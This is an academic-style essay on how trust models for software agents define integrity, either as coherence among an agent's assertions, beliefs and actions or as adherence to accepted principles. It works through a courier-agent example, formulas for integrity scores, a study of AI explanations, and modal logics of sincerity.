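# Integrity in trust models for software agents: coherence between what an agent says, believes and does

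## Agents, assertions, beliefs and actions

A trust model for software agents is a procedure that one program uses to estimate how far it can rely on another. The estimate usually covers several qualities, often including integrity. In some models, integrity means coherence, the extent to which an agent asserts what it believes and does what it says it will do. In others, it means keeping to principles that the relying party finds acceptable. Coherence relates assertions, actions and beliefs, which are not equally easy to observe. An assertion is a message that its recipient can store. An action is an event that others may or may not witness. A belief is part of the agent's internal state, which outsiders normally cannot access.

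### Software agents and what they believe

A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions towards goals and exchanges messages with other agents. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) lists four properties that make up the "weak notion of agency". An agent runs without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and state (autonomy). It communicates with other agents (social ability), responds in time to changes around it (reactivity), and takes the initiative in pursuit of its goals (pro-activeness). Many AI researchers use a stronger notion, in which the program is also described or built in terms of mental states such as belief and intention.

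Wooldridge and Jennings cite John McCarthy's answer to the suspicion that ascribing beliefs to machines is only anthropomorphism. He holds that the ascription is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone predict or repair the machine. Almost anything passes a loose version of that test. One can consistently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes somebody wants current. But this description is not useful, because anyone who knows how a switch works already has a shorter account of it.

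Trust models need more than a useful way to ascribe beliefs to agents. Comparing an assertion with a belief makes sense only if someone could, at least in principle, identify the belief without inferring it from the assertion, because otherwise every agent would be sincere by definition.

A BDI agent is a program with explicit components for its beliefs, desires and intentions. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, argue for this design using the example of an air-traffic system that has to sequence landing aircraft. No single sensor reading reveals the whole wind field, so the system must store the information it has gathered, and they call this store its beliefs. It may be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions, and its contents may be wrong. Desires record the system's objectives and their priorities. Intentions record the course of action it has currently chosen, which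 it reconsiders only when something significant changes. The system needs intentions because the world changes while it is acting. Working out the best action afresh at every step takes too long, and running a plan to its end regardless of events is risky.

In practice the beliefs are often a plain list of facts. A courier agent might hold `free(van1)` and `at(parcel7, depot)`. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan (2020), in *BDI Agent Architectures*, describe the loop that such a program runs, in which it collects new events, updates its beliefs, picks plans that suit those beliefs, carries out one step of a plan, and starts again. They also point out that many agent languages store only positive facts and treat whatever is missing as false. The language Jason also lets an agent store explicit negative facts. This difference matters for anyone who wants to check beliefs, because "the courier does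 not believe the van is free" and "the courier believes the van is not free" are one condition in some languages and two in others.

An agent built on a large language model has no such list unless its designers add one, and even that list may not match what the model has learned to treat as true, so the agent's beliefs have to be estimated.

### Why agents with different owners need trust models

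The simplest way to deal with dishonesty is to assume that all agents are honest. Wooldridge and Jennings describe two assumptions of this kind: veracity, that an agent will not knowingly communicate false information, and benevolence, that agents have no conflicting goals and so always try to do what others ask. Both are reasonable if one team writes every agent in the system.

Assuming that agents are honest stops being reasonable once anyone's program can join a system. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings describe such open systems in *Trust in multi-agent systems* (2004). The agents represent different stakeholders, and each is most plausibly designed to maximise its own gain. An agent can sell poor goods, leave as soon as the buyer has paid, and come back under another name. Good rules of interaction prevent some misconduct. For example, an auctioneer cannot tamper with bids that everyone hears.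 But the same open auction gives bidders no reason to reveal what the goods are worth to them, and rules that do force honesty can take considerable resources to run. Where the rules leave room for misconduct, each agent needs its own estimate of how far to trust the others.

Ramchurn and colleagues define trust as a belief that the other party "will do what it says it will", or will reciprocate, when it has an opportunity to gain by defecting. Most of this definition concerns coherence between words and deeds. The condition about defecting matters too, because a shop learns little about a courier from seeing it keep a promise it had no reason to break.

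The agent that decides whether to rely on another is the trustor, and the agent it may rely on is the trustee. Trustworthiness is the trustee's actual qualities, and trust is the trustor's estimate of them. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, write this as

T(x, y) = B_x(TW_y(x))

where x is the trustor, y the trustee, TW_y(x) the trustworthiness of y towards x, and B_x what x believes about it. The two sides can come apart in either direction. If x lets y drive and y lacks the skill, x has over-trusted and may end up in a crash. If y drives perfectly well and x walks instead, x has under-trusted and loses time.

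Leeftink, Abbink Spaink and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Model of Trustworthiness*, doubt that the distinction is so sharp, because a trustor always attributes trustworthiness to the trustee, which makes it partly subjective. This objection is strongest for qualities defined in terms of the trustor, such as adherence to principles the trustor finds acceptable. It is much weaker for coherence, because whether `free(van1)` was in the courier's belief base at nine o'clock does not depend on the trustor.

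Both groups take their account of trustworthiness from a study of human workplaces, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), which names three factors. Ability, which agent researchers often call competence, is the set of skills that give a party influence in a particular domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes the trustee wants to do it good, apart from any profit motive, which differs from Wooldridge and Jennings's use of the word. Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee adheres to principles the trustor finds acceptable. A match between words and actions is only one influence on that perception, alongside consistent past conduct, reports from third parties and a sense of justice. The factors can vary independently. A mentor with great integrity may know too little to help, or may know enough but feel no attachment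 to the person who needs help. Mayer and colleagues define trust itself as a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party, whereas Centeio Jorge and colleagues define it as a belief.

### Two kinds of assertion

Suppose a shop agent needs a parcel moved. At nine in the morning, another company's courier agent sends it the message "I have a free van and will deliver by noon". An assertion is a statement that presents something as true. This message contains two assertions, one about the current state of the world and one about what the courier itself will do.

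In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle distinguishes assertions from promises by their direction of fit, using an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. The two lists end up identical, but the detective's list is supposed to match what the shopper takes, while the shopper is supposed to take what is on his list. If the detective wrote "bacon" when the man took pork chops, he can fix the mistake by correcting his list. If the shopper gets home with pork chops instead of bacon, changing his list will not help. A courier agent's statement "I have a free van" works like the detective's list, and "will deliver by noon" works like the shopper's. If the courier finds that the van is in use, it can put things right by withdrawing the statement, but once it has missed noon, it cannot repair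 the promise by editing the message.

Statements and promises also express different states of mind. On Searle's account, a speaker who states something expresses a belief in it, and a speaker who promises an act expresses an intention to perform it. This holds even when the speaker is insincere and lacks the belief or intention, which is why "I promise to come but I do not intend to" sounds odd.

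Searle puts promises and assertions in different categories. Marsili (2016), in *Lying by Promising*, argues that a speaker cannot promise to do something without also asserting that they will do it, so an insincere promise can be a lie in the ordinary sense. J. L. Austin at one stage held that an insincere promise could not be a lie. Whether it counts as a lie matters little for trust models, and one term for both halves of the courier's message is convenient.

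Two consistency relations follow.

- Assertion-belief consistency, or sincerity: the agent believes what it asserts, whether or not it is true.
- Assertion-action consistency: the agent's later actions match what it said it would do.

The sincerity of the courier's nine o'clock message is fixed when the courier sends it, and nothing that happens at noon can change it. Assertion-action consistency can't be determined until the courier delivers or the deadline passes. Neither relation requires the courier to be right about the van. If its records are out of date and another driver took the van an hour earlier, "I have a free van" is sincere but false. This is a failure of competence, meaning that what an information source believes is true.

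### How intention connects the two

When the courier makes its promise at nine o'clock, it has not yet made the delivery, so the promise can only be compared with its intention. A promise is sincere if the agent intends the act, and the agent keeps it by doing the act. Intention is therefore connected to both what the agent says and what it does. A promise expresses an intention, and in a BDI agent that intention is also the stored plan that produces the action.

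Marsili's condition is slightly wider: a promise is insincere only if the speaker does not intend to perform the act, believes that it will not perform it, or both. For many BDI agents, the belief clause adds nothing. In Cohen and Levesque's 1990 theory of intention, an agent never believes that it will fail to bring about what it intends. Under this theory, a courier that believes it will not deliver cannot intend to deliver, so the simpler test of intention alone already classes its promise as insincere. The wider condition is needed for agents that do not fit the theory, which may well include language models.

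How much does a sincere promise tell the shop about noon? That depends on when the courier gives up an intention. Cohen and Levesque start from a persistent goal, which an agent drops only once it believes that it has reached the goal or that it never will. Rao and Georgeff describe a range of policies. A blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. A single-minded agent lets its beliefs change and drops an intention when they require it. An open-minded agent also lets its desires change. An open-minded courier could promise delivery at nine in complete sincerity, receive a better offer at ten, and drop the parcel with its van in perfect order. Sincerity gives the shop a reason to expect the van, and the reason is only as good as the policy behind it. (A publicly recorded commitment is one way to bind the courier whatever its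 policy.)

### The courier's four cases

To keep the cases simple, the two halves of the message are either both sincere or both insincere. In the sincere cases, the courier's beliefs list the van as free at nine, and the courier has adopted a plan to deliver by noon. In the insincere cases, its beliefs list the van as booked all day for a better-paid job. The courier has no plan to deliver and sends the message only to stop the shop from hiring a rival.

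| Case | Asserts what it believes | Does what it said | What the shop sees at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and kept | yes | yes | a parcel |
| Sincere, broken by a breakdown | yes | no | no parcel |
| Insincere but kept | no | yes | a parcel |
| Insincere and broken | no | no | no parcel |

When the promise is sincere and kept, the van leaves at ten and arrives at half past eleven, and there is nothing to explain.

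In the breakdown case the van also leaves at ten, but the engine fails on the road. The courier updates its beliefs, finds no plan that still reaches the shop by noon, and drops the intention as impossible. It meant what it said at nine but did not do it. The designer of a trust model has to choose whether to count this against the courier's integrity, which would make the measure of integrity depend partly on the quality of the engine.

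An insincere promise that the courier keeps is a difficult case. At half past nine the better-paying customer cancels, so the courier uses the idle van for the shop's parcel, which arrives at half past eleven. The shop has no way of knowing that it was lucky. Even the courier's statement "I have a free van", which was false at nine, would pass a check at ten.

Where the promise is insincere and broken, the other job goes ahead and the parcel stays in the depot.

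A single message can contain both sincere and insincere claims. For example, a courier may tell a customer that its van is free and that it will use the van for the customer's delivery. It may believe the first claim while intending to use the van for somebody else.

A shop that records only deliveries sees two outcomes where there are four cases. It cannot tell the honest delivery from the lucky one, or the breakdown from the deception. A longer record does not help by itself. Let s be the share of a courier's promises that are sincere, k the chance that it keeps a sincere promise, and m the chance that it keeps an insincere one. The delivery rate d that the shop observes is

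d = s·k + (1 − s)·m

which is one equation with three unknowns. Take a courier that is always sincere and has an old van, with s = 1 and k = 0.8. Its delivery rate is 0.8. Take another with a perfect van that is sincere in only 60 per cent of its promises and delivers on half of the rest because other jobs fall through. Its rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, which is again 0.8. If each promise turns out independently of the others, the two records look alike however many deliveries the shop counts.

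The two couriers' records may differ next month. If better-paid work becomes plentiful and fewer jobs fall through, the insincere courier will miss more deadlines, while the sincere courier's old van will break down about as often as before. A new engine would improve the sincere courier's record but wouldn't make the other courier sincere. The shop therefore has good reason to want to know which courier it is dealing with.

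It could ask for an explanation after each missed deadline. But "the engine failed" is another assertion, and a courier that lied at nine can send it as easily as one that did not. A position log from the van would be better evidence, if the courier cannot forge it. A van that stopped halfway to the shop with the parcel on board suggests that the courier was trying to deliver. The log cannot expose the insincere promise that the courier happened to keep, because it shows a van leaving the depot at ten and reaching the shop at half past eleven, exactly as it would for an honest delivery.

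## Integrity as coherence and integrity as adherence to accepted principles

Suppose the shop could read the courier's belief base as well as the van's position log, and found that the courier always believes what it asserts and does what it said it would do. The courier then has integrity in the sense of coherence, which requires only that an agent's statements, beliefs and actions match one another. If integrity instead means adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable, the shop still has to find out which principles the courier follows, because a coherent agent can consistently do something the shop objects to.

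### Why consistency may not be enough

Mayer and colleagues' definition of integrity underlies all the adherence models described below. They credit the philosopher Lynne McFall with showing why the trustor's acceptance of the principles matters as well as the trustee's adherence to them. McFall says that someone who follows any set of principles has personal integrity, but that moral integrity also depends on what the principles are. One of her examples is a man who lets nothing, including friendship and truth, stop him from becoming rich. He is completely consistent, but it would be absurd to praise his integrity.

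Mayer and colleagues draw the same conclusion about a party committed to profit at all costs, unless the trustor accepts that principle, in which case the party can have high integrity. The standard therefore depends on who is judging. Two trading agents that hold this principle could rate each other's integrity highly while a charity's agent rated both very low, and all three would be applying the definition correctly.

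Their remark that consistency is insufficient is about conduct, since a trustee may consistently act in its own interest. It also applies to words, because a self-serving courier can describe its policy accurately and then follow it. They make a related point about predictability with the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Employees can predict what will happen if they bring bad news, so they keep it to themselves.

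I think the objection succeeds against coherence as a complete account of integrity, or of what a trustor needs before relying on someone.

Coherence can still be worth measuring. If the courier is coherent, the shop can ask what its policy is, believe the answer, and decide whether the policy is acceptable. The shop can't rely on the answer of an incoherent courier, even one with acceptable principles. Some philosophical accounts of integrity also leave open what a person's values or principles are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saying that a person's mental states form an integrated self does not evaluate those states.

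Mayer and colleagues grant that a low integrity rating can result from either inconsistency or unacceptable principles, but hold that only the perceived level of integrity matters when someone evaluates trustworthiness. The level alone may be enough for choosing between couriers, but it is less helpful once the shop has to deal with one of them. A penalty clause may restrain a courier that breaks its word, but if a courier openly follows a policy the shop dislikes, the shop has to negotiate or find a different supplier.

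### Behavioral integrity

Management research has a concept much closer to coherence. In *Behavioral Integrity*, Simons (2002) uses that term for how closely managers' words and deeds appear to match, especially whether they keep their promises and act on the values they profess.

The meta-analysis *How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers* distinguishes behavioral integrity from moral integrity as Mayer and colleagues define it. Behavioral integrity excludes any evaluation of moral content and requires the manager to have voiced the values. A manager who acts on decent values without ever mentioning them can have moral integrity, but observers have no words to compare with the deeds. Simons also had a practical worry about moral content, that observers' own values may bias their perception of someone else's integrity.

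Behavioral integrity corresponds to consistency between what an agent says and what it does, as seen by an observer. It leaves out sincerity, so the courier that lied at nine about its delivery but, by luck, delivered as promised at half past eleven would still appear consistent to the shop.

The meta-analysis compared how strongly each kind of integrity is related to followers' trust and performance. Behavioral integrity had stronger effects than moral integrity on trust, on performance of assigned tasks, and on voluntary contributions beyond the job description. The result for trust contradicted the hypothesis that moral integrity would have the closer link with trust because moral judgements carry more emotion. The proposed explanation for the effect on performance is that a leader whose words and deeds match gives clearer instructions, so followers waste less effort working out what the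 leader really wants.

This is some evidence that coherence is worth measuring separately, though it comes from employees' perceptions of human leaders. The figures for moral integrity also come from an earlier meta-analysis, so differences between the two sets of studies may explain part of the gap. Mixing the concepts was a problem in Davis and Rothstein's 2006 meta-analysis of behavioral integrity, which combined measures of moral integrity with measures of broken employment expectations and included no study that measured behavioral integrity itself.

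### Adherence as similar priorities

Centeio Jorge and colleagues turn adherence into a comparison of values. They define integrity as the similarity between the values of a human and an agent, meaning that the two have similar priorities. If agent a is assessing human h, the rule is roughly

similarity(B_a(priority_h(V_h)), priority_a(V_a)) ↑ ⇒ B_a(integrity of h) ↑

where V_h and V_a are the two sets of values, priority is the ranking each party gives to its own set, and B_a marks what a believes. A matching rule lowers the belief when the similarity falls. The rules give only a direction, because the paper doesn't specify how to measure similarity between rankings.

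Their running example is a car that either a human or an artificial agent can drive. If the human puts helping others first, the agent might stop at an accident, call the emergency services and ask the human to check on the victims. The human may then trust it more. They also suggest that an agent could adjust its values to match the human's to become more trustworthy. This is odd given the everyday sense of integrity, because dropping one's priorities to please an observer would normally count against a person.

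Sometimes the assessing agent knows nothing about the other party's values. It then falls back on an integrity reputation, the average of what n other agents report:

IR_a(y) = (1/n) · Σ B_i(I_i(y))

Here y is the party under assessment and I_i(y) is its integrity as judged by reporting agent i, which compares y with its own priorities. Suppose three haulage firms that care mostly about speed report that a courier has high integrity. A shop that cares mostly about careful handling learns from these reports that the courier suits haulage firms. The shop can use the average to judge the courier by its own priorities only to the extent that the reporters share them.

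### Adherence as distance from wanted levels

Leeftink and colleagues give a numerical version. They define integrity as perceived adherence to a consistent set of principles that the trustor recognises and values, maintained even under temptation or at personal cost. A principle, for them, is a minimum acceptable level of satisfaction of some value. The trustor compares the level it wants for each value with the level that the trustee's plan would yield, and the difference is the tension:

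T_k = wanted level_k − expected level_k

The model then takes the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance over all n values and subtracts it from one:

D = √(T_1² + T_2² + … + T_n²)

I = 1 − D

Suppose the shop cares about punctuality, safety and low emissions, and looks at the courier's plan for the day.

| Value | Wanted | Expected | Tension | Tension squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuality | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
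| Safety | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Low emissions | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The squares add up to 0.25, so the distance is 0.5 and the integrity score is 0.5. The shop accepts the courier if the score reaches a threshold the shop chose.

The paper's formulas are not quite consistent. The text describes a score between 0 and 1, calculated by dividing the distance by its largest possible value. For n values that each run from 0 to 1, the largest Euclidean distance is √n, but the paper divides by n. The same formula also applies the distance to the wanted levels instead of the tensions, which is presumably a slip. The final definition omits the division. The choice of divisor considerably affects the example.

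| Divisor | Score for the courier | Lowest possible score with three values |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the final definition | 0.50 | −0.73 |
| n = 3, as printed | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| √3, the Euclidean maximum | 0.71 | 0 |

A shop with a threshold of 0.7 would reject the courier under the final definition and accept it under either of the others. Only dividing by √n gives the range that the text describes. Dividing by n also raises the lowest possible score to 1 − 1/√n, so an agent that failed completely on all of a hundred values would still score 0.9.

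Squaring the tensions causes a different problem, because it removes their sign. If the plan matched the wanted levels for punctuality and emissions but yielded 0.9 for safety instead of 0.6, the safety tension would be −0.3 and the score 0.7. A plan that yielded only 0.3 for safety would get the same score. But a principle is supposed to be a minimum, so exceeding it should not lower the score. Replacing negative tensions with zero would fix this.

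Even with the arithmetic corrected, the formula would not match the definition. The definition requires an agent to hold to its principles under temptation, but the formula evaluates one plan and has no term for temptation, past conduct or anything the courier has said. Honesty affects the score only if the trustor includes it among the values.

### Honest disclosure

Some adherence models include honesty. Singh and Singh (2022), in *Wasabi*, describe integrity as promoting the trustor's values and connect this with respect for society's norms and values. One property they list under integrity is that the trustee reveals its criteria and data honestly. They support the model with court cases, reasoning that juries and judges consider such questions carefully with money and personal freedom at stake.

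One case concerns the Ford Pinto, a compact car whose fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind. Singh and Singh class the faulty design as a failure of ability and Ford's apparent failure to disclose the defect as a failure of integrity. On their reading, the design led to compensatory damages, and the non-disclosure led to additional punitive damages. In another case, the owners of an apartment building lied to a Black couple, telling them that no units were available. The court again awarded punitive damages, which Singh and Singh take as a clear sign of an integrity violation.

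Only the landlords' conduct is plainly a failure of coherence, because they asserted something they did not believe. A manufacturer that says nothing about a fuel tank has made no assertion to compare with its beliefs. A duty to disclose therefore requires more than sincerity. A courier could pass every check of its statements without ever mentioning that its van has failed a safety inspection.

In *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, Singh and Mayer combine the two readings. An AI system loses integrity if the trustor finds its values unacceptable or if it does not reliably follow the values it claims to hold. They apply this to the whole organisation that uses the system, such as a bank that automates its mortgage decisions.

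The bank example also shows how integrity differs from benevolence. Suppose the bank's system favours married applicants. A married couple who object to discrimination against single people could see the system as benevolent towards them but low in integrity. If the system instead favours under-represented groups to promote diversity, an applicant outside those groups might see it as high in integrity but low in benevolence towards that applicant.

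### What happens when an agent talks about its integrity

*Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how people respond when an agent expresses integrity. The analysis covered 160 participants, who estimated the calories in photographs of food with an AI assistant's help. In each of 15 rounds, participants chose one of four answers, saw the assistant's answer and explanation, and then decided whose answer to submit. They gained ten points for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one. The assistant was wrong in the same four rounds for every participant.

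The explanations differed between four groups of 40. The baseline version gave the data source, the calorie count and the answer. The honesty version began with a statement that honesty is important, then acknowledged uncertainty and explained what the assistant's confidence figure meant. The transparency version described how the assistant reached its answer. The fairness version described possible bias, for example that the people who labelled the ingredients of an Indian curry were all from Western countries and none was a chef.

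Mehrotra and colleagues counted trust as appropriate when a participant correctly believed one performer was better and chose that performer. In a tie, either belief counted as correct. Participants also adjusted a trust meter from 0 to 100 after each round.

| Explanation | Rounds with appropriate trust | Estimated effect on trust meter, against baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.8% | – |
| Honesty | 43.3% | +7.8 points |
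| Transparency | 41.0% | +0.7 points (not significant) |
| Fairness | 55.2% | +4.1 points (not significant) |

Talking about honesty raised trust without making it noticeably more accurate. Trust became more accurate with the fairness explanation, which disclosed possible bias, but did not rise significantly on the meter. The three longer explanations averaged 125 to 130 words, against 55 for the baseline. Length might explain some of the difference from the baseline, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between fairness and honesty.

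The honesty effect was also larger when the assistant had just made a mistake. The 7.8-point advantage applies to rounds in which its answer was wrong. In rounds where it was right, the advantage estimated from the fitted model was 4.6 points smaller, at about 3.2. Participants who had read about the assistant's honesty were more forgiving of its errors, even though it made as many as in the other groups.

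For a trust model, the statement "I think it is important to be honest" is no better evidence than the courier's unsupported claim that its engine failed. Mehrotra and colleagues do not claim that their explanations cover everything that honesty means for an AI system. They also left out consistency and keeping commitments, which they thought belonged to longer interactions and to behaviour more than to explanations. The experiment therefore shows how people react to expressions of integrity, but not how they would react to an agent that keeps or breaks its word.

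### An open cheat and a well-meaning liar

Imagine a delivery platform whose rules require couriers to serve customers in order of booking. One courier announces that it will let anyone who pays extra jump the queue, and then does so. It believed what it announced and did what it said, so it is fully coherent. Its behavioral integrity is high too. But suppose a shop judges couriers on fairness alone, wants a level of 0.9, and expects this courier's plan to yield 0.1. The formula of Leeftink and colleagues gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. (With a single value, all three divisors are 1, so the versions agree.)

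Whether the courier is coherent depends on whether it agreed to the platform's rules when it registered. If it did, it has made two incompatible promises and must break one of them. Any measure of coherence needs a rule about which assertions count, and a designer who includes registration terms will catch many agents that cheat openly, without having to judge whether the rules are good. If the courier never agreed to the rules, breaking them does not make it incoherent. The announcement is still useful to the shop, which can pay extra, book earlier or go elsewhere.

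The well-meaning liar is a late courier that expects to arrive at 12:20 and knows that the only other van nearby could not get there before 3:00. It tells the shop that the parcel will arrive by noon so that the shop will not hire that van. Mayer and colleagues expect a benevolent party to be less motivated to lie, but this courier lies out of benevolence. It fails on coherence twice, because it neither believes its promise nor keeps it.

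Its adherence depends on the shop's list of values. Suppose the plan meets the wanted levels for safety and emissions and falls 0.1 short on punctuality. Without the division, the score is 0.9. If the shop adds honesty to the list, with a wanted level of 0.9 and an expected level of 0.2, the distance becomes √(0.01 + 0.49), or about 0.71, and the score drops to 0.29.

A trustor could therefore treat sincerity and promise keeping as two of its principles, which would make coherence a part of adherence. The drawback is that dishonesty lowers the score less as the number of values grows. With the √n correction, an agent that falls 0.7 short on honesty and meets every other wanted level scores 1 − 0.7/√n. That is 0.3 if honesty is the only value, 0.65 with four values and 0.86 with twenty-five. A shop with many concerns could easily overlook a habitual liar unless it also scored honesty separately.

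### How common the coherence reading is

Consistency between words and actions is a familiar meaning of integrity, though often one among several. Mehrotra and colleagues cite Palanski's review of the philosophical literature, which sorts definitions into five categories: wholeness, consistency of words and actions, consistency in adversity, being true to oneself, and moral behaviour. In management research, Jeavons describes integrity as continuity between appearance and reality, intention and action, and promise and performance. *How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers* reports that Palanski and Yammarino later urged leadership researchers to focus on consistency between words and actions.

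Studies of technology often use part of the coherence reading. According to the survey by Mehrotra and colleagues, McKnight's work on online commerce treats integrity as honesty and promise keeping, which comes close to the two consistencies. Jensen and colleagues measured the integrity of a drone system by its truthfulness, sincerity and commitment keeping, and by whether it performed as expected. The last item partly measures competence, because a sincere drone with a weak battery would score badly on it.

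Other studies combine the two readings of integrity. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) defines integrity as adherence to values and principles, shown through fairness, consistency and doing what one says. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an AI assistant on Reddit, measures integrity with a questionnaire that asks whether the assistant is honest, provides unbiased information and has integrity, but not whether it keeps promises.

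Among models for software agents, Sierra and Debenham describe honour as expected integrity, and use it to measure how far an agent's promises and information match what is observed. Centeio Jorge and colleagues and Leeftink and colleagues use "integrity" for a comparison of values. The queue-jumping courier could therefore truthfully report a score near 1 from one model and 0.2 from another, so agents that exchange integrity scores need to specify what they measured.

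## Consistency between assertions and beliefs

Sincerity is a property of individual statements, so a courier can be sincere about its van but insincere about its prices, and its sincerity can change over time. Most attempts to define sincerity precisely use modal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "agent j believes that".

### Sincerity among the properties of a source

The logician Robert Demolombe treats trust as an attitude towards one property of another agent, not towards the agent as a whole. Let B_j p mean that agent j believes p, and C_ji p that j tells agent i that p. In Demolombe's definition, which Leturc and Bonnet (2018), in *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, restate, i trusts j's sincerity about p when

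K_i(C_ji p ⇒ B_j p)

In words, i knows that if j tells it that p, then j believes p.

Amgoud and Demolombe (2014), in *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources*, keep the conditional but replace K_i with B_i, so that i only has to believe it. This suits a trust model better because it allows trust to be mistaken. On the usual meaning of knowledge, nobody can know a falsehood, so K_i would make it logically impossible for a shop to trust the sincerity of a courier that was lying to it.

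Demolombe distinguishes six properties of a source j that gives information to an agent i. Each is a conditional that links two of three statements about a proposition p: p is true, j believes p, and j tells i that p.

| Property of j | Conditional | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | C_ji p ⇒ B_j p | j believes what it tells i |
| Cooperativity | B_j p ⇒ C_ji p | j tells i what it believes |
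| Competence | B_j p ⇒ p | what j believes is true |
| Vigilance | p ⇒ B_j p | j believes whatever is true |
| Validity | C_ji p ⇒ p | what j tells i is true |
| Completeness | p ⇒ C_ji p | j tells i whatever is true |

Each of the six properties concerns a particular proposition, so a patient may trust a doctor's competence about one diagnosis and not about another. Under some of the properties, an agent asserts the proposition if it is true or if the agent believes it, so a trustor can learn from the agent's silence. If a guard's job is to warn residents when the lift fails, residents who trust the guard's completeness can conclude from the lack of a warning that the lift works.

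When people call an information source reliable, they usually mean something like validity. A person can trust a source's sincerity without trusting its reliability. *Trust, Belief and Honesty* (Pearce and Uridia, 2015) gives the example of a buyer at a flea market who accepts that the trader believes a used appliance works, but notices some damage and decides not to buy it.

Demolombe has a separate definition of trust in honesty:

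K_i(E_j p ⇒ P E_j p)

Here E_j p means that j brings it about that p, and P means that the norms in force permit this. The formula has no term for speech or belief, so honesty in this sense is closer to adherence than to coherence. The courier that openly sold places in the queue was sincere, but it was not honest in Demolombe's sense if the platform's rules applied to it. Leturc and Bonnet point out that the definition leaves out some of what people mean by honesty.

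Under the sincerity formula, the shop trusts the courier's sincerity about everything the courier has never mentioned, including matters on which the shop would expect it to lie. This follows because "if A then B" is true in ordinary logic whenever A is false, and because Amgoud and Demolombe assume that an agent notices when another agent has not told it something. The formula is therefore informative only once a message has arrived. Describing how the courier would behave if it did speak would require a stronger kind of conditional.

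### From sincerity to truth

A trustor that believes a sender is both sincere and competent can form a belief about the world from the sender's message. Let i be the shop, j the courier and p the statement "the van is free".

1. The shop trusts the courier's sincerity: B_i(C_ji p ⇒ B_j p).
2. The shop trusts the courier's competence: B_i(B_j p ⇒ p).
3. The shop chains the two conditionals and so trusts the courier's validity: B_i(C_ji p ⇒ p).
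4. The courier sends the message: C_ji p.
5. The shop notices the message: B_i C_ji p.
6. The shop concludes that the van is free: B_i p.

Step 5 requires a perfect communication channel, which Amgoud and Demolombe assume. The last line is still only the shop's belief, because the first two lines describe the shop's trust. It is certain that the van is free only if the courier actually is sincere and competent about it, and then p follows directly from C_ji p.

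If the shop does not trust the courier's competence, it can conclude only B_i B_j p, that is, it believes that the courier believes the van is free. It still has to find out whether the van is free. If it does not trust the courier's sincerity, it cannot even infer the courier's belief from the message. Amgoud and Demolombe describe a patient who trusts a doctor's competence in diagnosing cancer but suspects that the doctor wants to shield patients from bad news. If the doctor says there is no cancer, the patient will not believe it.

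The derivation does not work in reverse, because a source can be valid without being sincere. A doctor may pass on an assistant's diagnosis without having any opinion about it. If the assistant is sincere and competent, what the doctor tells the patient is true, even though the doctor does not believe it. A long record of true statements is therefore evidence of validity but is not enough to establish sincerity, which an outsider may be unable to establish at all.

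### A logic of trust in sincerity

Leturc and Bonnet make trust in sincerity a basic operator, governed by five axioms, instead of defining it through communication. The formula T_ij p means that agent i trusts agent j's sincerity about p. They intend it for cases where i has already received j's statement and accepts that j believes it. Their belief operator follows the standard rules that an agent has no contradictory beliefs, believes the logical consequences of its beliefs, and is aware of what it does and does not believe.

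- Closure: T_ij(p ⇒ q) ⇒ (T_ij p ⇒ T_ij q). If i trusts j both about p and about "if p then q", it also trusts j about q.
- No contradiction: T_ij p ⇒ ¬T_ij ¬p. If i trusts j about p, it does not trust j about the opposite.
- Awareness of trust: T_ij p ⇒ B_i T_ij p. If i trusts j about p, it believes that it does.
- Awareness of lack of trust: ¬T_ij p ⇒ B_i ¬T_ij p. If i does not trust j about p, it believes that it does not.
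- Sincerity: T_ij p ⇒ B_i B_j p. If i trusts j about p, it believes that j believes p.

The necessitation rule also makes every agent trust every other agent about all theorems of the logic, even those no one has stated.

Leturc and Bonnet defend the ban on contradictions with the example of police officers who trust witnesses until they hear contradictory accounts from them. The ban does not need its own axiom, because it follows from the sincerity axiom and the rules for belief. If the shop trusted the courier about both p and ¬p, the sincerity axiom would give B_i B_j p and B_i B_j ¬p, so the shop would believe that the courier holds contradictory beliefs. The shop also believes the rules for belief, which make contradictory beliefs impossible, so its own beliefs would be inconsistent.

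The sincerity axiom holds in only one direction. The shop may believe that the courier thinks the van is free and still withhold its trust, since it could be wrong about what the courier thinks. However, Leturc and Bonnet prove that B_i B_j p implies ¬T_ij ¬p, so if the shop believes that the courier thinks the van is free, it cannot trust the courier's sincerity when the courier announces that the van is busy.

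The axioms do not require i to agree with j. An agent can believe that someone is a good mechanic and still trust the sincerity of another agent that denies it.

### How trust in judgement differs

An earlier logic by Churn-Jung Liau, published in 2003, concerns trust in another agent's judgement. Let J_ij p mean that i trusts j's judgement about p. Liau's central axiom is

(B_i C_ji p ∧ J_ij p) ⇒ B_i p

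If agent i believes that agent j has told it p, and trusts j's judgement about p, then i believes p. For example, a shop that trusts a courier's judgement about a van can form a belief about the van directly from the courier's message, without first inferring what the courier believes.

| | Trust in judgement (Liau) | Trust in sincerity (Leturc and Bonnet) |
|---|---|---|
| What i may conclude once j has asserted p | p | j believes p |
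| i trusts one speaker about both p and ¬p | possible | impossible |
| i trusts two speakers who contradict each other | impossible | possible |
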